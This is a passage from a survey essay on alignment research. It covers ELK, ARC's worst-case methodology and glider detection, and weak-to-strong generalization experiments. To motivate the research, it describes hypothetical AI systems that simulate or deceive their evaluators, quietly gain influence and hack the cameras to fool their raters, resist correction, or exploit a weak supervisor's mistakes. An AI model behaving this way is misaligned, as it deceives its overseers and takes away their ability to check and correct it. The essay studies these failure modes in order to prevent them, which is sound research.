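| Diamond in place, camera working | diamond | "safe" | "safe" | "safe" |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | empty stand | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Diamond stolen, screen in front of camera | diamond | "safe" | "gone" | "safe" |

If the developers train only on the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score. If they include the last one and the person labels it wrongly, the honest reporter loses points for answering correctly. They could install another camera and correct that label. But a reporter that predicts what people with two cameras would believe would also get a perfect score, and it will fail when a thief fools both cameras.

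Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. Let Y be the fact in question, *o* everything the AI observes, and P_A the probabilities in the AI's own model of the world. An answer *y* is honest if

P_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(Y = *ŷ* | *o*) for every other possible answer *ŷ*.

An honest answer can be false if the AI is mistaken. But in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI is honest exactly when its answers are true, so rewarding true answers seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

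The theorems give two conditions under which this can fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that gets the best possible score in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that it doesn't favor some AIs over others that do equally well on the training cases.

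That condition makes the result weaker than the paper's title suggests. Real training procedures favour some networks over others with the same score, and developers can also look inside a network instead of judging only its answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the ontology identification problem. They do show that correct labels aren't enough, so something else has to favour the honest reporter, but they don't propose what that could be.

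ELK focuses on the difficulty that an AI may understand a situation better than the people judging it, without also raising the question of what people value. Its example question is whether a diamond is in a vault, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

### One plausible failure is enough

Turner's diamond story describes a way training might go well, but Christiano wouldn't accept a method on that basis. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then looks for any plausible story in which the method produces such an AI or can't compete with ordinary training. When he finds one, he changes the method or looks for a different method.

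Christiano starts with a method much like the one in the vault. An AI predicts videos of possible futures, people rate them, and the AI searches for plans that will get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that involves gaining influence in ways the raters can't see, then using that influence to hack the cameras and show them something better than any real future. Christiano isn't sure this would happen, but he knows of nothing that rules it out, so he rejects the method.

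One possible fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. Christiano imagines a case where this fails. The AI has searched an enormous number of possible models of the world and found one that predicts things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a distant computer. The assistants can't help people check this model, because nobody can divide the search into pieces small enough for an assistant to redo. If people refuse to use the model, they fall behind competitors who do, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras from somewhere people can't see.

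Another repair is to search only for models that people can understand and that predict the videos. Here Christiano imagines an AI whose model is a simulation of atoms, with an easy way to read the video data directly from the atoms. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would lengthen the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

This last story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But Christiano found he could repair it by giving the AI a model simpler than physics and still foreign to people, so he went back to looking for a better method.

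He has several reasons for working this way. Predicting what will probably happen requires knowing what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with size, and nobody knows most of this. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often much easier, so he can reject ideas quickly. He can also use extreme toy cases, since a method meant to work in the worst case should work in those too. A method that survives has a good chance of working on future systems whose design nobody can yet predict.

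In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He thought failure would also be useful, because it would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable. He compared this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, which is unsolved but has led to results explaining why it is hard. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted experimental work to go on at the same time.

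ARC acknowledges the main drawback of worst-case reasoning, which is that it may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic networks. A method could work on every network anyone ever trains and still fail on an imaginary one that simulates atoms. Christiano replies that real networks will probably do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation, among many other things. He doubts that a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking will succeed on complicated ones. This reply is reasonable for methods that have to understand everything a network does, but less convincing for methods that depend on training having a helpful bias, since an imaginary network doesn't have to share that bias.

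It is also unclear what makes a failure story plausible. Theorists who study ordinary algorithms can write down the exact input on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Christiano points to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later defined security precisely. When Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a failure story is good enough to make him change direction, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also admitted that he had probably always had a failure story for iterated amplification, the version of the AI-assistant idea that he had worked on for years. Researchers can easily use the standard to reject a method, but it doesn't help them decide when to give up on a whole family of methods.

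Christiano described egregious misalignment as a strange and extreme failure, and Yudkowsky objected. Christiano compared it to opening a malicious file that makes a computer record everything its owner types. He said this may well happen by default, but a competent programmer should be able to prevent it. Another participant added that most possible bridges would fall down, yet real ones rarely collapse on the day they are finished. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that would stay up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for alignment.

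ARC applied the standard to ELK in public. After the report came out, Christiano described several other researchers' proposals on ARC's blog and gave one or two counterexamples to each. This was quick because it needed no experiments, but it could also seem remote from real systems. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

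### Starting with the hardest part

The rival standard is to identify the hardest part of alignment and work on that first. Johannes Mayer argues for it using a project with three parts, A, B and C, of which C is the hardest. Suppose each part takes a year to attempt, A and B are certain to succeed, and C has one chance in five. Leaving C until last always takes three years. Starting with C takes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 years, because four times out of five C fails and the project ends after one year. The solution to C may also determine what A and B have to look like, in which case early work on them is wasted even if C succeeds.

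This assumes that the researcher knows which part is C and can tell after a year that it has failed, but people in alignment disagree about both.

Soares used a version of this standard in 2022 to review many of the field's research plans. For him, the hard part is what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to a wide range of new situations, while whatever kept its goals in line with its designers' intentions will not carry over in the same way. His precedent is evolution and birth control, the comparison that Pope disputes. He asked whether each plan would help with this problem and concluded that most either assumed it away or tried to get around it.

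The review ranks several target problems by difficulty. Making as much diamond as possible is easier than making two identical strawberries and then stopping, because the diamond AI doesn't have to be corrigible and diamond is a simpler concept. Getting an AI to answer questions truthfully is harder than getting it to make diamond. Diamond has a short physical definition, but a definition of truthful communication has to cover what the AI told its operators and what they came to believe. It also has to specify which translations of the AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what an honest speaker may leave out.

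Soares infers that the truthfulness problem contains the whole diamond problem. In both, developers have to keep a very capable system directed at one concept of their choice, and truth is the harder concept. If he is right, nobody should expect to build a truthful superhuman AI before they know how to build a diamond maximizer. The person who mainly wrote the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI largely agreed. He wrote that training an AI to be truthful was never a plan for avoiding the central problems, and that the hard parts of making AI truthful resemble those of making it aligned.

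Two arguments weaken the ranking. One commenter thought the solution to the left turn might depend on which goal the developers want to instil. If so, work on getting an AI to learn human values could succeed without showing anyone how to specify a simple goal, except by running the entire value-learning process with diamonds as the target. ELK also doesn't obviously require an AI that pursues truth, because a reporter could read a fact out of the AI's model without having any goals in the world. ELK contains the diamond problem only if the reporter itself has to be a powerful agent.

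Soares argues that a reporter trained alongside an AI could stop understanding it just as the AI becomes dangerous. He imagines researchers who scan mammals' brains throughout their evolution and learn to decode vision very well, until one species invents language and abstract mathematics and the scanning tools can no longer follow its thoughts. To keep up with the AI, the reporter would have to understand an alien mind, which might take a great deal of intelligence, and its developers would then have to keep it honest through its own left turn. Soares adds that the AI's new abilities might come from knowledge it has accumulated by itself, as much human ability comes from culture, so further training might not remove the problem in time.

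A member of ARC replied that Soares had misread the aim. The AI might not know that it will behave deceptively, so nobody at ARC planned to rely on asking it. They wanted answers to a limited set of questions that would be enough to judge an action's consequences, and were comfortable not understanding much of the AI's other thinking. The member also acknowledged that ELK wasn't meant to deal with the left turn. By Soares's standard, that limitation is the whole complaint, but it is an objection to ARC's choice of problem and doesn't show that ELK is a bad way to solve that problem.

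Soares did think John Wentworth's line of research was aimed at the real problem. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will end up with many of the same ones. If researchers understood the common form of these concepts, they might be able to find them in an AI even after its way of thinking had changed. Soares thought Wentworth was probably wrong about this, but he praised the work because success would be a first step towards directing an AI at a chosen concept.

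Wentworth chooses problems by looking for obstacles that many strategies run into. Plans based on honest reporting, on human feedback and on reading a network's internal workings may all need an account of how concepts in the network correspond to things in the world. If they do, work on that account is useful whichever plan turns out best. Knowing which strategy is right then matters less, though somebody still has to recognise that the strategies share an obstacle.

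### How to know where the hard part is

Christiano replied to the review by questioning how anyone identifies the hard part. He would look for the hardest problems that people can describe concretely and try to make progress on those. He accepts that other problems will come up later and that solving one may leave most of alignment unsolved. He thinks researchers shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they can see fairly concretely where it gets stuck.

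Wentworth summarised this, uncharitably by his own account, as assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem isn't the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already state clearly will never get to it. Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty and explain why it defeats particular methods, not being able to state it formally. He would take the left turn more seriously if Soares had examined many plausible methods, seen them fail, and then introduced the idea to explain what the failures had in common. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

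The two positions had become similar by then. In both, researchers look for an obstacle that keeps coming up, but Christiano wants to see the failed attempts first. Another commenter described an advantage of this requirement. Without it, someone could search forever for a precise statement of an imagined hard part that doesn't exist. The left turn may be such a part. Shah thought it unlikely and preferred to work on the situations he expected, while the researcher Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of around 20 per cent.

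The hard part may also be real but impossible to solve. Mayer's researcher learns this early and saves two years, which is a benefit if there is another project to move to. For alignment, the alternative is often a plan that avoids the hard part, which is the only sensible choice if the hard part can't be solved. Soares criticises plans of this kind. Eric Drexler, for example, proposes using many narrow AI services instead of one general agent. Soares objects that more general systems will arrive and cause a catastrophe before the narrow ones can help, which has to be defended as a prediction about timing.

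### Finding a glider

The vault story leaves "knowing" vague, because nobody can say what a belief about a diamond looks like inside a large network. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* removes most of that vagueness by setting the problem in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules, or what a glider is, have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its cell is alive.

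Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1 per cent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps (0.001 × 0.001). The scientists observe this on 0.01 per cent of steps, 100 times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B, call it a glider, and train a model to predict the sensor readings. ARC supposes that this model fills a large grid at random, with 10 per cent of the cells alive, and runs the real rules. The task is to find gliders in the model without knowing what they look like, and then to tell whether a new pair of readings came from a glider or from something else.

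ARC proposes looking for the reason the readings are related. The simplest estimate treats all cells as independent. It predicts that the share of live cells falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent after one step and 0.75 per cent after two, and it includes no connection between A and B. A better explanation adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004 per cent per cell. (A glider has four successive shapes with five live cells each, and 4 × 0.1⁵ is 0.00004.) If nothing blocks it, the glider sets off A and then, 100 steps later, B. This raises the predicted rate from almost nothing to about 0.004 per cent, which is still too low, but the explanation is of the right kind.

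The explanation can now serve as a detector. For any new pair of readings, a program checks whether a glider appeared in the model and whether its path was clear. If both are true, it attributes the readings to a glider. Similarly, an honest reporter in the vault would check whether the footage shows a diamond for the usual reason, which is that there is a diamond.

Other things can occasionally set off both sensors, such as an acorn, which is a small pattern that grows into a large mess, or a machine built to deceive the scientists. These events account for a tiny part of the correlation, so a full explanation of the training data would include them, and the detector would count them as gliders. ARC's solution is to look for any explanation that covers at least, say, 99.9 per cent of the correlation in training but doesn't cover the new case. If acorns account for only 0.01 per cent, an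 explanation that leaves them out still passes, so the detector flags an acorn as possibly not a glider.

But the same test also flags some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If no guns appeared in training, the explanation covers only gliders that form by chance at the start, so the test flags those from a gun. The scientists wanted to detect gliders, but their test detects anomalies. In the vault, the same kind of test would raise an alarm whenever the diamond was safe for an unfamiliar reason, such as a new kind of lock.

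ARC hoped to fix this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. Whether a glider came from a gun or from chance, its passage through A with a clear path to B is the last event that accounts for both. The program would look for an explanation that covers the correlation in training and each sensor's firing in the new case, but not the connection between those two firings. Such an explanation would exist if separate gliders had set off A and B, and ARC hoped that none would exist if a single glider had set off both. ARC wasn't sure the proposal would work, or even what it means to talk about a correlation in a single case.

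Another gap could cause the program to flag everything. If a new case has any property that was rare in training, such as a particular cell being alive, someone can split the argument for gliders into one version for when that cell is alive and one for when it is dead, then drop the first. What remains still explains nearly all of the training data but not the new case, so the program flags it. ARC would have to rule out such artificial splits, and it had ideas for doing so but no proof.

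The example simplifies ELK a great deal because the world has simple rules, the AI's model uses the same cells as the world, and a glider has an exact definition, which the reader knows even though the scientists don't. It keeps the task of identifying a thing through its effects and telling it apart from anything else that produces the same effects. ARC thinks that a solution should carry over to Yudkowsky's strawberry task, at least to the part about whether a real strawberry ends up on the plate. People could define a strawberry as the usual common cause of a certain shape, colour, smell and taste, without writing down what one is made of.

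That is one possible way to point at a diamond or a strawberry without a theory of human values. It does need an explanation of the AI's model, which ARC supplied by hand in the glider example. A network with trillions of adjustable values won't come with one. By both Christiano's and Soares's standards, finding such explanations was the next problem to work on.

### Competing with random samples

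ARC spent the following years trying to define such explanations and find them automatically. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports that the work had lacked a benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. That year, ARC adopted the benchmark that a method should estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs.

A simple plan for safe training motivates this benchmark. Developers build a detector that outputs 1 if an AI's action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, then train the AI to minimize the detector's average output. This plan could fail because a clever AI might fool the detector, or because catastrophes may be too rare to show up in any sample. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it would take around 10¹⁸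 random inputs. Someone who knew the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs, or about three million in total, and multiply the three estimates.

ARC conjectures that this kind of knowledge can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. If a network's output on random inputs has variance V, averaging N samples gives an expected squared error of V/N. Under the principle, every network has an explanation, at most roughly as large as the network, that lets a suitable program achieve an error of V/N or less in about the time needed to run the network on N inputs. The program must derive its estimate from the network's structure and may not treat a few inputs as representative of the rest. ARC has no formal definition of that last requirement.

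An early version of the principle had an obvious loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC now requires the explanation to help with a question chosen at random from a large set, so it can't list every answer in advance. The explanation can be as large as the network and as unreadable to people, as long as a program can use it. ARC also wants finding the explanation to take about as long as training the network, so doing both would take roughly twice as long as training alone.

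The clearest result so far concerns untrained networks, whose weights are still random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of simple networks of this kind without running them on any inputs. The method passes an approximate description of the inputs' statistics from layer to layer. When the number of layers is fixed and the number of units in each layer, *n*, is large, it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they were often slower in practice because the code had not been optimised.

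The method did even better on rare events. Using as much computation as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. For N = 1,000,000, that means an event with a 1 in 100 million chance, which would almost certainly not appear in a million samples. ARC also used such estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked but didn't outperform ordinary training.

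None of this yet works on a fully trained network. The method starts by assuming that the units' activity follows a bell curve, then corrects for the most basic departures from it. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the program would have to track the right ones. ARC compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the remaining step, updating the explanation each time training changes the network, to be much harder. By 2025 it had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC reports on its blog that it has since opened a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

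The benchmark gives ARC clear successes and failures, which the vault story never did. But it addresses catastrophes that are too rare to sample, and *Competing with sampling* mostly leaves aside the AI that fools its detector, which corresponds to the thief with the screen. ARC has therefore put off the problem that made ELK worth posing until it solves another one. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back as executive director, writes that he still believes explanations would let developers train an AI on the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind the glider detector. He hasn't spent much time on that recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

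The programme now depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, so researchers could use the methods that train networks to explain them too. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

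He defends the bet as a backup. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he doubts that people will have time to invent a replacement by then. He also agrees more with the critics of his earlier approach than he used to. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods like ARC's. If ARC's bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

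## Weak models supervising strong ones: does the experiment resemble the future problem?

ARC studied human simulators mostly theoretically. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied much the same worry experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI, which trained its chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and they expected this method to stop working once people could no longer judge the answers. For example, a superhuman assistant might write a million lines of code, and nobody could tell whether it was safe to run. Since no such assistant existed, they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

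The small model is the weak supervisor, and the large one is its student. The student could learn to copy the supervisor, mistakes included. The hope is that it will do better, because it has already learned a great deal from predicting text. The supervisor would then only need to show the student which of its existing abilities people want it to use. When a student outperforms its supervisor in this way, Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization.

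### How the experiment works

The experimenters split a dataset with known answers in half. They train the small model on the first half and have it label the second half, errors and all. They then train the large model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also train a copy of the large model on the correct answers, and its score is the ceiling. All three models take the same test, and the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

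PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 78 and the ceiling 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. A program can compute this number, so the problem also suits automated researchers.

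The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics; chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move; and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred.

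For the language questions, Burns and colleagues also tried adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. Let *w* be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let *s* be 1 if the student currently leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no. Training then pushes the student towards

target = (1 − α) × *w* + α × *s*.

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3, but the student rates yes as more likely than no. Ordinary training would push the student towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student grows more confident in its disagreement. The method counts as yes the half of each batch to which the student gives the highest probability of yes. This suits the experiment because the experimenters had balanced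 the datasets so that half the answers were yes.

### Three tasks, three different results

On the language questions, students trained in the ordinary way recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak. Larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but it made results slightly worse when the two models were close in size.

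In chess, by contrast, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor, and some played worse than they had before any training on puzzles. A student only slightly larger than its supervisor could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap, but the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Results improved when the small model trained a medium one, which then trained a larger one. This stepwise training helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

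In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30 to 40 per cent if the experimenters also stopped training when the student did best on the real test, a point they could identify only because they had the correct answers.

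These models are now old, and the exact percentages matter less than the differences between tasks. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers align chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new methods.

### Resemblance as a standard

ARC rejects a method if it can find one plausible way the method could fail. Burns and colleagues judge a problem by how closely it resembles the future one. They call an experiment analogous if its results don't rely on assumptions that will later be false. Since nobody knows what superhuman models will be like, they ask researchers to list the remaining differences, vary the experiment to see which ones matter, and update the experiment as models change. They also value methods that are useful today, but they think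 experimental alignment research too often puts present usefulness ahead of resemblance to the future problem.

The first difference on the paper's list concerns imitation. A model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to copy its human supervisors. The experiment is too easy in this respect, because today's large models are surprisingly bad at copying small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

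Burns and colleagues tested how much imitation matters by making it trivial. They added the supervisor's opinion to every question and asked what the student thought. With ordinary training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, the best method on the language questions, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. The student had become much like ARC's human simulator, and the confidence loss did little to prevent this.

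The second difference, which also makes the experiment too easy, is that the student was trained on a great deal of human writing. Its training data probably included simple science questions much like those in the test, and for chess it included games by fairly strong players. A future model may work out things that no person has written down, and these may be harder to get out of it.

To check, Burns and colleagues used student models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier that scored 56.6 per cent, supervised a newer model whose ceiling was 74.9. The student reached 64.2, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers in training, though recognising objects in photographs is something humans can already do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical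 reason to think that some earlier learning is essential. In its simplified mathematical model, a student can outdo its supervisor if earlier training has brought it close enough to the right answer. The student improves at first, then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's systematic errors.

Human supervisors will also make different mistakes than small language models do, which could make the experiment easier or harder than the future problem. If a supervisor's errors are random, nothing about the questions predicts them, so the student does best by learning the right rule. But if the supervisor always goes wrong on long questions, the student can learn to make the same errors. When Burns and colleagues gave student models several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, the results varied widely. They suggested having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest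 models to see whether human errors gave similar results.

The experiment measures how well a student predicts preferences, but it leaves out the next step, in which developers would train another AI to score highly on those predictions. That AI might find and exploit the student's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also assume that a model trained only to predict text will have no long-term goals of its own and so no reason to deceive its supervisor. If future systems do exploit such mistakes or deceive their supervisors, the experiment is easier than the problem it is meant to represent.

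Some features of the experiment make it harder than the future problem. The small model has to label everything alone, while real supervisors could ask other AIs to criticise an answer or break it into parts. The widest gaps between the weak and strong models are also larger than Burns and colleagues' plan requires. They want to align a moderately superhuman model first and have it do further alignment research, which they suggest might mean bridging a gap of at most about 10,000-fold in computing power.

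Most of the known differences make the experiment too easy, so its failures are better evidence than its successes. If ordinary training can't recover much of the gap in reward modelling even when the student is bad at copying its supervisor and has read plenty of human opinions, it will probably do no better without those advantages. A success, such as an 80 per cent PGR on language questions, is much weaker evidence that a method will work later. But there may be other differences that nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how to estimate the combined effect of them all.

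### Unfamiliar data

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled examples of the same kind it had trained on. People supervising a superhuman AI would often have to judge things they had never seen before, and might misjudge them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs altered in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 alterations, the student did worse than its supervisor.

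RAVEN, a proposed remedy, uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN outperformed the best alternatives by more than 30 per cent. But it depends on at least some of the supervisors labelling the new data accurately, and human supervisors might all make the same mistakes.

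Reward models have a similar problem when the student is the one tested on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others in the same broad category, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, answer style and instructions to raters. A student could do well on the dataset it had trained on but gain little on another. In one case, it beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the training dataset but by only 0.52 on a different one.

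Their results also show that PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling, with some values above 1,500 per cent and others below −1,300 per cent. If the supervisor scores 80.0, the ceiling 80.1 and the student 81.5, a gain of 1.5 points produces a PGR of 1.5/0.1 = 15, or 1,500 per cent. Le and colleagues therefore report the gain in percentage points, separately for familiar and unfamiliar data.

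Training on weak labels may damage general knowledge the student already had. ANCHOR, a method meant to prevent this, penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from what it was before this training. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks at cases where a strong model becomes confidently wrong about examples in its supervisor's blind spots. It suggests using variation in the strong model's answers as an early warning. The confidence loss could make these errors worse, because it strengthens whichever answer the strong model already favours, right or wrong. The loss helps only where the strong model's judgement is usually better than its supervisor's,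 and the supervisor may not be able to identify those cases.

Related methods have similar trouble. Some researchers train a model on easy questions and hope it will generalise to hard ones, or use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests of these methods were too kind. They built datasets with three features that real problems are likely to have:

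- Something other than truth stands out, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one answer, or a statement's political leaning.
- Nearly all the training examples have the same answer, as when 99 per cent of a set of computer commands are safe and the task is to find the malicious ones.
- Some questions have no answer the model could know, such as which political ideals are right, and a good method should be less confident about these.

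None of the methods worked reliably on any of these datasets, and combining them helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, but the second feature is a clear problem for the original confidence loss, which would count half of every batch as malicious even if only 1 per cent of the commands were. Burns and colleagues say the fraction should be worked out from the supervisor's answers when a dataset isn't balanced, but a weak supervisor might miss most of the attacks.

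### Concepts the student already has

Burns and colleagues don't try to define human values. Some of their datasets ask for ethical judgements, but they score these the same way as science questions. Their plan assumes that people can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the hard philosophical questions about values. It also assumes that the strong model already has a suitable concept, such as honesty, and one natural enough for weak labels to pick out.

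*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple case where the second assumption fails. The experimenters pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, then asked a language model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. A method that relies on the model's own idea of a good poem did no better than guessing. In weak-to-strong training, the labels could reveal the preference, but the supervisor would then be teaching the student something new. If human values contain many details that are as hard to guess as this one, it is less plausible that we can get everything from what the student already knows. Honesty looks like a better candidate for this approach, because a model needs some idea of truth to predict text well.

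### From observed requirements to unobserved ones

The follow-ups all concern whether good results in one setting carry over to another. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define alignment by this question. They argue that nobody can write one proxy objective that captures what people want from a complicated system, but that people can write many smaller ones, each covering one requirement. They then ask whether a system trained on some of the requirements also meets the others.

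Each requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ that measures how badly the system does, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the worst acceptable average. The requirements themselves come from a larger distribution T, which stands for everything people want. The aim is to find a system *h* that makes this probability as small as possible:

P( average of ℓ(*h*, *x*) over situations *x* from D > τ ), for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

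Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use self-driving cars to explain why the thresholds matter. Suppose car A has an average loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and 0.50 in rare emergencies, while car B has 0.12 and 0.05. If one situation in a thousand is an emergency, A's overall average is about 0.100 and B's is about 0.120, so A looks better. With separate thresholds of 0.15 for ordinary roads and 0.10 for emergencies, B passes both and A fails the second. Driving more smoothly on ordinary roads would not help A pass, because it already meets that threshold.

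Their firmest results are about checking a system after training. They assume that the losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, that nobody changes the system during the check, and that the evaluators can draw new requirements and new situations independently from the right distributions. The evaluators can then estimate how much worse the system does on all requirements than on the ones it trained on. To get within ε of the true difference, they need a number of new requirements proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. In the worst case, no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

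In a simpler check, evaluators accept the system only if it passes every new requirement in a sample. Suppose they want to reject any system that misses more than 1 per cent of all requirements by more than 0.1, and will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting such a system. By the paper's formulas, they need 600 new requirements with 35 situations for each, or 21,000 situations, regardless of the system's size or complexity. Le and colleagues had only three datasets in each category, so present tests of weak-to-strong training fall far short of this.

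The paper also describes a training method in which developers repeatedly train a model, find the requirements it does worst on, and give those more weight when training the next one. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The method assumes that some model meets practically every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training gets close to the best possible model for any weighting. If both assumptions hold, then with high probability the combined system meets every requirement it was trained on. For 100 requirements, a margin of 0.2 after allowing for imperfect training, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula for this guarantee gives about 6,100 rounds of training, each of which produces a new model.

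Neither result establishes when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open. They point out that it can be answered if there are only finitely many possible systems and the evaluators can measure every loss exactly. In that case, with enough requirements, it is unlikely that any system looks much better on them than it really is. But the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible systems. For a network with a billion adjustable 16-bit values, a standard bound of this kind calls for more than 500 billion requirements to get within 0.1 of the true loss. Real networks generalise from far less data than such bounds suggest, and nobody has a good theory of why.

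The guarantees also depend on T. Checking 600 requirements won't reveal a danger that the people writing them never thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI generate requirements, but it might share blind spots with the system it tests. The sample has to include the kinds of situation that a superhuman AI will face, so resemblance to the future problem matters here as much as it does for Burns and colleagues.

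Evaluators must also be able to measure the loss on each new requirement. They can do this in weak-to-strong experiments because they have the correct answers and hide them from the student. For work that people can't judge, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can measure performance directly, so developers would have to predict how a system's training will generalise. The check in *Alignment via Generalization* can't replace that prediction, because it needs those same performance measurements.

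## Sparse autoencoders: testing an intermediate goal on a practical task

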